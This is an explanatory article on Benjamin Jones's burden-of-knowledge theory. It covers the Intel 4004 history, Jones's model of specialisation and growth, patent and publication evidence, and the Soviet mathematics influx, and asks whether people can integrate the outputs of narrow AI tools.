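# The burden of knowledge and whether humans can integrate the output of specialist AI

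## What is the burden of knowledge, and what has it to do with narrow AI?

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a newcomer must learn before adding something new. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, introduced the term in work on inventors he began circulating in the early 2000s. He argued that as a society learns more, each new inventor or scientist has to study longer, masters a smaller part of existing knowledge, and relies more on colleagues who have mastered other parts. Economists use the idea when they discuss whether innovation is getting harder. It also comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, because AI tools now produce a great many specialist results that somebody has to make sense of together.

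### The first microprocessor

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2004) introduced the idea with the story of the microprocessor, a computer's central processing unit on a single chip, as told by Michael Malone in 1995. In 1969 Intel, a chip company less than a year old, agreed to develop chips for Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker. Ted Hoff, an Intel engineer, had been using a small general-purpose computer in his work. He thought that something equally simple, programmed to behave like a calculator, could replace Busicom's complicated planned design. Hoff worked out the architecture (the processor's main parts and the instructions it would carry out) with his colleague Stan Mazor and Masatoshi Shima, a Busicom engineer.

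Then the project stalled. Hoff and Mazor did not know how to turn the architecture into a working chip, so they also could not tell whether the architecture had flaws. They needed another specialist, Federico Faggin. Jones concludes that the microprocessor was "one person's inspiration, but four people's invention".

The missing skill was chip design. A chip designer takes a specification, draws detailed diagrams of logic gates, and uses them to work out where each transistor goes on the silicon, as Cass (2018) explains in *Chip Hall of Fame*. Hoff had a doctorate from Stanford and had built computer hardware, but neither he nor Mazor had ever designed a chip, according to *History of 4004*, the four engineers' own account (Faggin, Hoff and colleagues). Faggin had helped develop the type of manufacturing process Intel was using, and years earlier had helped design and build a small computer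 in Italy. He joined Intel in April 1970 and by January 1971 had a working processor, the Intel 4004, with about 2,300 transistors.

*The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (Aspray, 1997) shows that engineers at several other organisations had thought of putting a computer on a chip, and that Hoff knew of some of their work. This complicates Malone's version, in which probably only one person in the world knew how to take the next step. The delay at Intel had ordinary causes too. Chip designers were scarce, Intel's own were busy with memory chips, and the company gave the Busicom contract low priority. The head of the design group also seems to have hesitated over Faggin because the two had clashed at a previous employer.

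Aspray's details still support Jones's broader point, because they show how little each specialist could understand of the others' work. Shima arrived at Intel with logic diagrams that he considered 80 to 90 percent complete, but nobody there could follow them. He had to explain the calculator's printer, keyboard and display to people who had never seen such equipment. Shima did not know that the semiconductor industry had standard chip packages, and he had drawn chips with at least twice the standard number of pins.

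### Why learning has to start again

Jones builds on two observations. First, nobody is born at the knowledge frontier, the edge of what is known in a field, so innovators must reach it before they can go beyond it. To stand on the shoulders of giants, as he puts it, "one must first climb up their backs". Second, the frontier moves, because each generation's discoveries become part of what the next has to learn.

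People cannot leave their knowledge to an heir as they can a factory or money. Textbooks, notes and software shorten a chip designer's training, but each new designer still has to learn the material at a human pace and have enough of a career left to use it.

A newcomer facing a larger body of knowledge can study for longer or study a smaller share of it. The second option reduces breadth of expertise, the share of all fields in which one person has reached the frontier. If the knowledge in every field doubled, and people kept learning at the same speed for the same number of years, each person could master only half as large a share. Jones (2009, *Review of Economic Studies*) argues that longer training and narrower expertise both reduce what an individual innovator can achieve, and that innovators therefore rely more on teams. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk for the Federal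 Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he noted that the two Wright brothers built the first airframe, while designing and manufacturing just the jet engines of a modern airliner takes, by his count, people from 30 different PhD disciplines.

The burden of knowledge does not have to grow. A new idea can replace or simplify old ones, which leaves less to learn. A student of astronomy today can skip most of the geometry that medieval astronomers used to predict the positions of the planets. Jones allowed for this from the start, and linked it to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view of science as a series of revolutions. Whether the burden has grown is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could differ between fields.

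Coordination cost is the time, money and output lost in making specialists' work fit together. Jones leaves it out of his formal model by assuming that a team forms instantly and for free. Intel, by contrast, took about six months to find someone for Faggin's job, and Shima spent a good part of the previous summer explaining calculators. A theory of why people specialise can omit coordination cost for simplicity, but it matters much more to the question of what happens after the specialists, or the machines, have done their part.

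### Narrow AI and general AI

A narrow AI system is very capable in one domain or task but is not built to act across many. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind that predicts the shape a protein folds into. It led to a Nobel Prize in 2024 but, as Jones remarks, "it doesn't do anything else". Another DeepMind program, GNoME, proposes new materials that should be stable, and has suggested about ten times as many as people already knew of. "Narrow" describes only the range of such a system, and within their range both programs do work that no human team could do at the same scale.

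General AI is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, including moving between domains. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses a similar term, "general-purpose AI", for models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit that description. This is a lower standard, since a system could meet it and still be unable to do much of the intellectual work that people do.

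Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI may overcome the limits of human creativity by drawing together knowledge from more fields than any one person could learn. A system with that ability would carry some of the burden of knowledge itself. A narrow tool takes over only one specialist's task and gives the result to a person who may never have learned that specialism. For example, someone using a tool that predicts a protein's shape doesn't need to know how to make the prediction, but still has to know what the shape is useful for.

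### Choosing, checking and combining

Integration means choosing which specialist results matter, checking them and combining them into a decision, design or theory. The integrator is the person, group or system that does this. Shima was an integrator for part of the 4004 project. He checked the logic of Faggin's chips and told Faggin how they would fit into the calculator. He could do this because he knew the calculator and had by then learned a good deal about the chips.

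A person can integrate knowledge from different fields without being an inventor. Albert Einstein described the burden of knowledge long before it had a name, in *Zu Dr. Berliners siebzigstem Geburtstag* (1932), a birthday tribute to the journal editor Arnold Berliner. Science had grown enormously, he wrote, while the "assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited", so each investigator had to work in a smaller and smaller section. He compared the result to the Tower of Babel. The English text in Einstein's *The World as I See It* also praises Berliner for running a journal that kept scientists informed enough about other fields to form their own judgments. Berliner had to fight his authors to get prose that non-specialists could follow.

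A drug project shows what the work involves. Suppose a small team wants a treatment for a certain cancer and has three very good narrow AI tools: one for protein structure, one for toxicity and one for clinical trial design.

The team has to choose between proteins almost at once, because the structure tool can supply the shapes of thousands and the team has the money to pursue only one or two. To choose well, its members need to know things they can't work out from the shapes: which proteins drive this cancer, which of those a drug could plausibly reach, and which patients have no good treatment.

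The team also has to check the results it receives, and even a correct result can mislead. Cells modify many proteins after making them, for instance by attaching phosphate groups, and Jones notes that these changes affect what a protein does in ways that its fold alone does not reveal. Someone who did not know this could assume that an accurate shape is enough to explain the protein's role in the tumour. The toxicity estimate may be reliable for familiar kinds of compound but poor for the unusual one the team has found.

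*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research partnerships between people and AI, examines how hard such checking can be. To evaluate an AI contribution, a researcher has to understand how it relates to the question, what it assumes, what evidence supports it and how an error in it would affect the rest of the work. The paper argues that this can take more expertise and attention than a person has, especially when the outputs are long or depend on one another. The argument is conceptual, with no measure of how often this happens, but it applies to general systems as well as narrow ones. Jones describes chatting with ChatGPT about quantum mechanics, which is not his field, and seeming to learn something without being able to tell whether it was true.

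Even if the team knew that every tool's result was correct, it would still have to combine the results. Suppose that, of two candidate compounds, the one that binds better to the protein is also more toxic. The less toxic one binds weakly, so patients would need a higher dose, which may bring back the toxicity. The trial has to test a particular dose in a particular group of patients, so its design depends on how the team settles this trade-off. If the toxicity estimate later changes, the team may have to reconsider both the compound and the trial.

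Few teams are equipped for all of this. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study that also uses drug discovery as its example, describes a computational biology team that is skilled at using computers to search for and improve molecules but lacks expertise in clinical trials or large-scale manufacturing. Such a team can hire or consult specialists in those areas, or trust a tool it can't evaluate.

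### When one step limits the rest

A binding constraint is the step that limits the whole process, so speeding up any other step adds little. Jones gives the example of a rocket with a thousand parts but no engine, which will not fly however good the other parts are.

If a project needs one year of analysis followed by one year of laboratory work, a tool that did the analysis instantly would cut the total from two years to one. No further improvement in the tool could make the project any faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's Law. Jones thinks research in many fields works in roughly this way.

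Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, describes bottlenecks with a different formula. He writes research productivity as a product of four factors:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

The factors stand for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. If any of them is close to zero, so is the product, and in that sense a weak stage holds back the whole. But doubling any one factor still doubles the product, however weak the others are. A design tool ten times as good would make research ten times as productive even if testing did not improve. Under Amdahl's Law, most of that gain would be lost waiting for test results. Both economists speak of bottlenecks, but only Jones's version has a strictly binding constraint. The value of ever better narrow tools depends heavily on which version is closer to the truth.

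Some economists already describe research as a job for separate AI tools, with people working between them. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into stages that call for different kinds of AI, and treats human judgment as indispensable. Others propose this arrangement as a policy, under which developers would build only narrow systems and humans would combine the results.

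The worry about such a world is that narrow tools would produce results in many fields faster than people could absorb them. Someone would still have to choose, check and combine those results. That takes knowledge of several fields at once, which the burden of knowledge makes harder for any one person to acquire. People's capacity to integrate results would then limit progress, and better tools would add little.

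## How does a growing stock of knowledge push people to specialise?

Growing knowledge doesn't automatically make people more specialised, because it also makes societies richer, and richer societies can afford more education. If people's learning keeps pace with the growth of knowledge, they can stay as broad as their predecessors or even become broader. Jones built a mathematical model to work out when they can keep pace.

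In early drafts, Jones presented the model first and then tested its predictions. In the 2009 published version, he started with six facts about inventors and then used the model to show how they could arise together. He also gave more prominence to a puzzle about the 20th century, when research effort grew enormously but productivity growth did not speed up.

### A circle of knowledge

Everyone in the model chooses a career at birth. Production workers need no training and earn a wage. Innovators first pay for an education, then earn money by licensing their ideas to firms.

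All knowledge lies on a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch of it might be electronics, another biochemistry, another economics. An innovator picks a point on the circle and a distance b to the right of it, and learns everything known along that stretch. The number b is her breadth of expertise, so b = 1/4 means that she has reached the frontier in a quarter of all fields. The depth of knowledge, D, is the amount there is to know at each point, and Jones assumes it is the same all the way round. She therefore has to learn an amount b times D, and her education costs

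E = (bD)^ε

The exponent ε describes how quickly the cost rises as she learns more. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

Depth depends on productivity, X, which in this model is output per production worker:

D = X^δ

If δ is 1, knowledge deepens exactly as fast as productivity rises. If δ is 1/2, productivity has to quadruple before depth doubles. A negative δ is also possible, and would mean that there is less to learn as productivity rises. (These Greek letters have nothing to do with the ones in Oettl's formula.)

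Once educated, an innovator gets ideas at random. Each idea has a width k, the stretch of the circle that someone must know to carry it out. In Jones's 2004 draft, one example is a statistician who thinks of a new statistical method and may be able to develop it alone. Another is an engineer with an idea for a new space shuttle, which needs far more expertise than any one engineer has.

If the idea's width, k, is no larger than the innovator's breadth of expertise, b, she works alone. Otherwise she finds a teammate whose expertise begins where hers ends, then another, until the team covers the whole width. Because everyone in her generation has the same breadth, the team has k/b members, rounded up. An idea of width 0.6 needs two people if each covers half the circle, and three if each covers a quarter.

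### Why education takes a fixed share of income

Broader knowledge takes more learning, so people in the model need a reason to acquire it. Jones assumes that people who know more have more facts, theories and methods to build new ideas from. An innovator's expected income is proportional to b^β, where b is the breadth of her knowledge and β is positive. If β is 1, doubling her breadth doubles her expected income. Her income also depends on things she can't control, such as the size of the market for her inventions.

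How much education should she buy? Increasing her breadth by 1 percent raises her lifetime income by about β percent and the cost of her education by about ε percent. She should keep going until the extra income only just covers the extra cost, which happens when

β × lifetime income = ε × E

Rearranging, education takes up a share β/ε of her lifetime income, counted before she pays for the education. With β = 1 and ε = 2 the share is one half. That is unrealistically high, but the point is that the share does not depend on how rich the society is or how much there is to know. (The result requires ε to be larger than β. If it isn't, each further bit of breadth is worth more than it costs, and she learns the entire circle.)

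Innovators' incomes also have to keep up with wages. If innovators earned more than production workers after paying for their education, more people would choose to innovate, and they would duplicate one another's work until the advantage disappeared. Wages grow at the same rate as productivity, g, so innovators' incomes do too. Innovators spend a fixed share of their income on education, so this spending also grows at rate g.

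The rest is algebra. The cost formula implies that the amount learned, bD, grows at g/ε. Depth grows at δg. Breadth must make up the difference, so

growth rate of b = g/ε − δg = −(δ − 1/ε)g

Breadth shrinks only if δ is greater than 1/ε. People therefore specialise only if knowledge grows faster than their increasing spending on education lets them learn. In the table, productivity doubles and ε is 2. Spending on education also doubles, which lets people learn 41 percent more.

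| δ | Change in depth of knowledge | Change in amount learned | Change in breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +19% | +41% | +19% |
| 1/2 | +41% | +41% | none |
| 1 | +100% | +41% | −29% |

In the last row, knowledge doubles but breadth falls by less than a third. It would fall by half if each generation got only as much education as the one before. Jones (2022) simplifies the model in the lecture slides *Human Capital and Innovation* by setting ε at 1, so breadth shrinks whenever δ is above 1.

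### The effect on economic growth

Narrower innovators have fewer ideas or less valuable ones, which slows productivity growth. To find out by how much, Jones looks for a steady path, on which productivity grows at the same rate every year. That rate is

g = (1 − σ)gL / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

The symbols that have not come up yet are:

- **gL** is the growth rate of the population. More people means more innovators, and also more customers for each invention.
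- **σ** measures duplication. If σ is 0.2, doubling the number of people in a specialism cuts the output of each by about 13 percent.
- **χ** measures how existing technology affects an innovator's output. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if people have already found the easiest ideas, which economists call "fishing out".

The last term in the denominator, β(δ − 1/ε), is the effect of the burden of knowledge. The part in brackets measures how fast breadth shrinks for each percent of productivity growth, and β measures how much that narrowing affects an innovator's output.

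For example, suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year, with σ = 0.2, χ = 0.5, β = 1, ε = 2 and δ = 1. The top of the fraction is 0.8 percent and the bottom is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so productivity grows by 0.8 percent a year. Breadth falls at half that rate, 0.4 percent a year.

If breadth held steady, the burden term would be zero, the bottom of the fraction would be 0.5, and productivity would grow by 1.6 percent a year. After a century, productivity would be almost five times its starting level, compared with a little over twice if people specialise. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that specialisation can have a large effect on growth even if people's breadth takes more than 170 years to halve.

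The steady growth rate in the formula also depends on population growth, and it is zero if the population stops growing, with or without a burden of knowledge. This is common in models in which innovation gets harder, because sustained growth then requires ever more researchers.

The growth rate alone is not enough to detect a burden of knowledge. In the example, growth would also be 0.8 percent if people were not becoming narrower but past discoveries had stopped making new ones easier (χ = 0 instead of 0.5). Jones therefore looked for evidence in the careers of individual innovators, since the fishing-out idea gives no reason to expect longer training, narrower expertise or larger teams.

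### Why teams grow

Suppose ideas are equally likely to have any width between 0 and 1. If each innovator covers half the circle, half of all ideas need one person and the other half need two, so the average team has 1.5 members. If each innovator's breadth halves to a quarter of the circle, teams of one, two, three and four are equally common, and the average rises to 2.5.

This calculation assumes that people's ideas stay just as wide when their knowledge narrows. But someone who knows only a quarter of the circle might not think of projects that span all of it. Jones considers this possibility in an appendix, where he distinguishes an innovator's "reach" (how wide her ideas are) from her "grasp" (how much she knows). In the simple case he works through, teams get larger as long as reach shrinks more slowly than grasp.

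If the breadth of innovators' expertise and the breadth of their ideas shrank together, teams would stay the same size. In the example, innovators who covered a quarter of the circle would have ideas no wider than half of it, and the average team would again be 1.5. Team size would then be a poor guide to specialisation, since no one would think of the widest ideas and so no one would need a larger team to carry them out.

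### Six predictions

The model makes three predictions about how innovators change over time and three about how they differ between fields.

1. Each generation of innovators gets more education than the last.
2. Innovators become more specialised over time if δ is greater than 1/ε.
3. Teams become larger over time under the same condition.
4. Innovators are more specialised in fields where knowledge is deeper.
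5. Teams are larger in those fields.
6. Innovators get the same amount of education in every field.

The last prediction, that people learn the same amount in deep and shallow fields, is surprising because a field with twice as much to learn would seem to require longer training. To compare fields, Jones gives each one its own circle and depth. If innovators in a deep field earned less after paying for their education, newcomers would choose shallower fields until incomes were equal again. Since education takes the same share of income in every field, equal incomes mean equal spending on education. People in a field that is twice as deep therefore learn the same amount in total but cover half the breadth.

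That argument depends on ε and β being the same in every field. If the value of breadth or the difficulty of learning differed between fields, the share of income going to education would differ too, and so would training.

Longer training, the first prediction, is not by itself evidence of a growing burden, because rising incomes increase education in the model even if there is no more to learn than before. Longer training together with narrower expertise would be stronger evidence. If people were covering a smaller part of the circle and its depth had not changed, they would have less to learn and should need less education. Jones uses patent records to test all six predictions.

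In the model so far, education costs money but takes no time. In an extended version, Jones also has innovators train for years before they can earn. The six predictions still hold on a steady growth path, but longer training leaves less of a career in which to innovate. This can reduce growth even if breadth stays the same.

### What if teams are not free?

In the basic model, forming a team costs nothing. The person with the idea keeps all the profit, because potential teammates compete to join until they are willing to help for free. Every idea gets carried out as long as there is somebody with each piece of the necessary expertise.

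So specialisation does harm in the model only because narrower people are less creative. Combining their knowledge in the model never causes the kind of difficulty Intel had.

Jones notes in a footnote that if teams were costly, innovators would be less willing to form large ones, and breadth would become more valuable because broader innovators need fewer teammates. If team members shared the team's income, a broader innovator would also keep more of it. In either case, narrow experts would abandon more of the ideas that need broad knowledge.

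Suppose every idea is worth $100,000 and each additional teammate costs $40,000 in time and effort. When innovators each cover half the circle, no idea needs more than one extra person, so every idea is worth carrying out. When they each cover a quarter, a quarter of all ideas need four people. The three extra teammates would cost $120,000, so nobody pursues those ideas. Counting abandoned ideas as worth nothing, the average idea then brings in $45,000 after the cost of teammates, compared with $80,000 when innovators cover half the circle. If teammates cost nothing, the average would be $100,000 in both cases.

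Because the four-person projects in the example are too hard to coordinate and are abandoned, the average team has two members instead of 2.5. A researcher who looked only at completed inventions would underestimate how much people had come to need one another, because the projects that needed the most people would be missing from the records.

Later work relaxes the assumption. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang assume that boundaries between firms limit which inventors can work together, so the right expert may work for another company. In *The Rise of Research Teams*, Jones points out that scientists' careers depend on getting credit for discoveries, and that teamwork divides this credit and makes it harder to tell who deserves it. The innovator in the basic model doesn't face this problem because she keeps all the profit from her idea. Both points suggest that the basic model understates the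 drawbacks of specialisation, but neither undermines its explanation of why people specialise.

### Two ways out

The model's outlook for growth is pessimistic if the burden of knowledge keeps rising, but Jones describes two ways to escape.

Knowledge might become more valuable. If each discovery opens up enough new possibilities, growth can continue even as each person knows a smaller share of what there is to know. In the numerical example, raising χ from 0.5 to 1 would bring productivity growth back up to 1.6 percent a year. If χ reached 1.5, the denominator would be zero, and a constant number of innovators could sustain growth. Jones did not think the 20th century gave much reason for optimism, though he saw nothing to stop the balance from changing.

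This escape does not keep people broad. When χ is 1, faster growth also makes knowledge deepen faster, and breadth falls by 0.8 percent a year, twice the earlier rate. Experts know less about one another's fields as society gets richer. That is not a problem in a model where teamwork uses no resources. If teamwork does use resources, some of the extra growth would go into combining what the experts know.

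The other escape is for knowledge to become quicker to learn, as it can after a scientific revolution. Jones's example is early 20th-century physics, when quantum mechanics changed the foundations of the field. During that period, physicists finished their doctorates and made their great discoveries at younger ages, which did not happen in the other fields he compared.

The example supports the idea that a revolution can lighten the burden, but it doesn't fit the basic model perfectly. That model predicts that physicists with less to learn would become broader and get as much education as everyone else, but they started younger instead. The extended model, which includes years of training, is more compatible with this because it predicts equal training across fields only when growth is steady, which it isn't during a revolution.

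Better teaching could have a similar effect without waiting for a revolution. Jones argues that the speed at which one generation passes its knowledge to the next matters a great deal for growth, and that teachers' pay and curriculum design can both affect it. But teaching would have to keep improving for as long as knowledge kept deepening. To hold breadth steady in the example, with productivity growing by 1.6 percent a year, teaching would have to become about 0.8 percent more effective every year. At that rate, the amount students learn for the same cost would have to double about every 87 years. Jones thinks there is probably a physiological limit to how fast people can learn.

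## Do innovators train longer, specialise more and work in larger teams because knowledge grows?

In the last quarter of the 20th century, inventors with American patents started a little later in life, moved between fields less often and worked in larger teams. All three changes fit the burden of knowledge, but each could have other causes. The best evidence that growing knowledge played a part comes from mathematics, where the end of the Soviet Union suddenly gave researchers elsewhere much more to learn. Newer evidence fits this explanation less well, because teams have kept growing since 2010 but their members do not seem to have become more specialised.

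### What patents reveal about inventors

Jones used a database of the 2.9 million patents that the United States granted from 1963 to 1999. The records for the 2.1 million granted from 1975 onwards include the inventors' names and the earlier patents each patent cites.

Team size was the simplest thing to measure. The average patent had 1.70 inventors in 1975 and 2.25 at the end of the period, an increase of about a third. Teams grew in all 36 technology categories that Jones examined, and among patents owned by companies, governments and individuals. So the average did not rise just because more patents came from fields with large teams, such as drugs.

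Patents don't give inventors' dates of birth, so to find their ages Jones ran a program that looked them up by name and postcode on AnyBirthday.com, which held birth dates for 135 million Americans. It found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors whose postcodes he had. They were not a random sample. A patent gives an inventor's postcode only if she has not yet signed over the rights, so the people in the sample had probably all worked independently at some point. In other ways they looked fairly ordinary. For example, their other patents went to companies about as often as most inventors' patents did.

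The age trend rests on a much smaller group of 6,541 inventors. The inventor names start in 1975, so a 50-year-old who first appears in 1980 may have been patenting for decades. Jones therefore kept only people who first appeared between the ages of 25 and 35, in 1985 or later. Their average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, though the exact figure depends on the age limits. He found no rise among people who first appeared after 35. A first patent is also only a rough sign of when training ended, since someone can finish studying at 26 and not have a patentable idea until 31.

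Jones measured specialisation by how often inventors switched between the patent office's 414 technology classes from one patent to the next. He counted only people who invented alone, because a team member can move into a new field by relying on a colleague who already knows it.

Jones also had to allow for the data ending in 1999. Inventors are more likely to change field after a long gap between patents, and the last years of the data could contain only short gaps. This would have made inventors look more specialised over time even if nothing had changed. He therefore used only pairs of applications made within three years of each other, which restricted the analysis to 1975 to 1993. Solo inventors changed class between patents about 54 percent of the time on average. The rate fell by roughly 3 percentage points per decade, or 6 percent of the average, and it fell in 34 of the 36 categories.

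The decline in how often solo inventors change fields may not apply to inventors in general. As teamwork spread, people with wide-ranging ideas may have joined teams, leaving solo patents to those whose projects stayed within one field. Solo inventors as a group would then have changed fields less often even if no individual had become more specialised.

### Deep and shallow fields

Jones's model also predicts that fields with more to learn will have larger teams and more specialised experts. Team sizes differed between fields, with an average of 2.90 inventors on drug patents and 1.41 on patents for amusement devices.

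Jones measured how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back to 1975. Patents with larger citation trees tended to have larger teams. Citing habits don't explain this, because large teams cited slightly less. Solo inventors were also less likely to change fields after a patent with a large tree, but Jones put less weight on this result. The tree consists mostly of recent patents, so a large one might only mean that the field is doing well, and inventors have little reason to leave such a field.

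According to the model, training should be equally long in deep and shallow fields. In 30 of the 36 categories, the average age at first patent was about 29, and furniture hardly differed from nuclear technology. But Jones compared only people within an age range of about ten years, so the averages could not have differed much. If most people in some field got their first patent at 40, the comparison would have included only the field's youngest inventors, whose average age might still have been about 29.

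### Later achievements and larger teams in science

Great discoveries have also been coming later in life. Jones found that the average age at which 544 Nobel Prize winners did their prize-winning work rose by about six years per century. For 286 inventors of what technological almanacs list as great inventions, it rose by about five. Individual ages vary so much that the date explains only about 3 percent of the variation in age among the Nobel winners, and part of the trend could reflect an ageing population of scientists. In the United States, people in all the major fields also finished their doctorates at older ages in 1986 than in 1967, because they spent more years in their doctoral programmes.

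The growth of teams is even more widespread. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) points out that over the second half of the 20th century, teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 fields of social science and 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities. Even in mathematics, which has a reputation for solitary work, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 percent.

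Papers by teams have also gained a growing citation advantage over papers by individuals. According to *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025), large teams had only a slight advantage over small ones between 1970 and 1990. This advantage grew later, but the most cited papers came from teams of 31 to 100 people rather than the largest teams.

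### Are individuals still becoming narrower?

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied the careers of 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. They measured how quickly the number of fields a scientist has published in (F) grows with her number of papers (N):

F ∝ N^β

A scientist with a high β keeps entering new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72. Each time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65 percent. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a physicist with a β of 0.23, the increase was about 17 percent.

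Lin and colleagues define generalists as the quarter of scientists with the highest β. The share of generalists among new scientists fell over the period in all ten disciplines they examined, and it fell most in the natural sciences. This is the longest-running evidence that individuals have become more specialised. The trend is averaged over 20 years at a time, so it gives little indication of recent changes.

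Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 500 articles per year from 2010 to 2025 in each of six broad fields, from medicine to the arts and humanities, which left 47,959 articles after a few exclusions. Between 2010 and 2022, the average team grew by about 37 percent. The topics within each paper moved slightly closer together, but the works that papers cited covered as wide a range as before, or a slightly wider one.

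To measure the breadth of individuals, Nee and colleagues picked one author at random from some of the papers and looked at her publications from the previous five years. They gave each pair of topics a distance: 0 if they were the same, 1/3 if they belonged to the same subfield, 2/3 if they shared only a broad field, and 1 if they came from different fields. An author's breadth is the average distance between two topics picked at random from her recent work. Someone who divided her work equally between one topic in medicine and one in physics would score 0.5, because two random picks would come from different fields half the time.

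On this scale, authors in 2019–2022 scored 0.019 higher than authors in 2010–2014, after adjustments for field, career length and number of recent publications. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.008 to a rise of 0.046, so there may have been no change. The typical score in the earlier period was roughly 0.7. If breadth had declined from that level by 6 percent per decade, as field switching did among Jones's solo inventors, the score would have fallen by about 0.035. The results of Nee and colleagues make a fall of that size unlikely.

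It is no longer safe to assume that people always become more specialised as knowledge grows, but the underlying trend could still have continued. Nee and colleagues studied only authors with at least three earlier publications, many of whom would have chosen their specialities long before 2010. Lin and colleagues counted newcomers, whom the theory expects to change first. Publications can also exaggerate the breadth of a person's knowledge. A statistician who joins a cancer study and then a climate study appears to have worked in two distant fields, though she may have done the same kind of statistics in both. This becomes more common as teams grow, so authors could look just as broad as before while knowing less about the subjects of their papers.

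Even so, the recent pattern doesn't quite match Jones's model, in which teams grow because each person has a smaller share of the knowledge an idea requires. If papers now cover slightly fewer topics and their authors each cover as many as ever, teams should be getting smaller. Either expertise is narrowing in ways that lists of topics don't show, or something else is making teams grow.

### Other reasons for larger teams

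Agrawal and colleagues list several other possible causes of larger teams. Email and cheaper travel have made it easier to collaborate at a distance. Some research now depends on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, that many people have to share. Authorship customs may have changed, so that people who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements now appear as authors. Researchers may also collaborate to spread their risks. A scientist who needs publications to get promoted is safer with a part in four joint projects than with one of her own.

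Equipment costs cannot explain much in mathematics, but the other three explanations could apply almost anywhere. Changes in authorship customs would enlarge teams without making anyone more specialised, so evidence of specialisation suggests they are not the whole explanation. The effects of easier communication are harder to distinguish from those of the burden of knowledge. When partners are easy to find, people have less reason to learn a second field and may specialise more even if knowledge has not grown.

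### What happened when Soviet mathematics became available

The ideal experiment for telling these causes apart would add a large amount of knowledge to some fields but not others and change nothing else. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to this experiment in theoretical mathematics.

Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted foreign travel and publication, and few mathematicians elsewhere could read Russian. Around 1990 the restrictions ended, and decades of work quickly became available. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. He then learned from a Soviet colleague that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

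The Soviets were much stronger in some subfields than in others. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) had ranked 33 subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras). They excluded every paper with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not inflate team sizes. This left about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010.

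| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, as they would if email or new authorship customs had affected all mathematicians. But they grew more in the subfields where there was suddenly more to learn. The extra growth was 8 percent after controls for lasting differences between subfields and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. Email could explain this extra growth only if, starting around 1990, it helped people who study integral equations more than people who study manifolds.

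The gap in team size between the two groups was stable through the 1970s and 1980s and began to widen after 1990. The widening became statistically clear after about eight years, and the gap was still growing in 2010. A slow response makes sense if most of the change came from new mathematicians, who first had to train. But it also means some other difference between the subfields had more time to affect team size.

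Agrawal and colleagues then looked for signs that mathematicians were using the Soviet work. In a sample of about 1,000 papers from leading journals, those in Soviet-rich subfields began to cite Soviet journals more often relative to papers in other subfields, and most of the increase came from papers with larger teams.

Authors in Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialised. The number of narrow topics in which an author had published over the previous five years fell by about 7 percent relative to authors in other subfields. Among people five years into their careers, the relative fall was 6 percent. But when Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the fall was only about 1 percent. Most mathematicians seem not to have narrowed their work much in response to the new knowledge, but those who came later were narrower from the start. Jones's model predicts this,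 because people in it choose their breadth before their careers begin.

Agrawal and colleagues roughly estimate that the influx of knowledge might account for a quarter of the growth of teams in Soviet-rich subfields. Teams there grew by 33 percent, and the 8 percent attributed to the influx is about 24 percent of that. The ordinary growth of knowledge probably enlarged teams in both groups of subfields, which would make the estimate too low. But the researchers decline to call it a minimum, because a sudden influx may be harder to absorb than the same amount of knowledge arriving gradually, so the effect in normal times could be smaller.

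The result also depends on which subfields are compared. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the ten most Soviet-rich subfields with all the rest, the extra growth was only about 4 percent. When they used the whole ranking as a continuous scale, they found no statistically clear effect. Some weakening is to be expected in these tests, because subfields in the middle of the ranking differ less from one another. But the main comparison has only three subfields on each side, so something peculiar to one or two of them could have influenced it.

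### Were mathematicians responding to competition?

After the Soviet collapse, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with theirs became less productive and produced fewer outstanding papers. The less successful among these Americans were more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing. Mathematicians facing this competition might have started to collaborate simply to spread their risks, rather than because knowledge had grown. This is an important objection, because the competition was strongest in the subfields that received the most new knowledge.

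Agrawal and colleagues tested this with journals from Japan, which is strong in mathematics but had no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. Teams in those journals also grew more in the Soviet-rich subfields, by about 7 percent.

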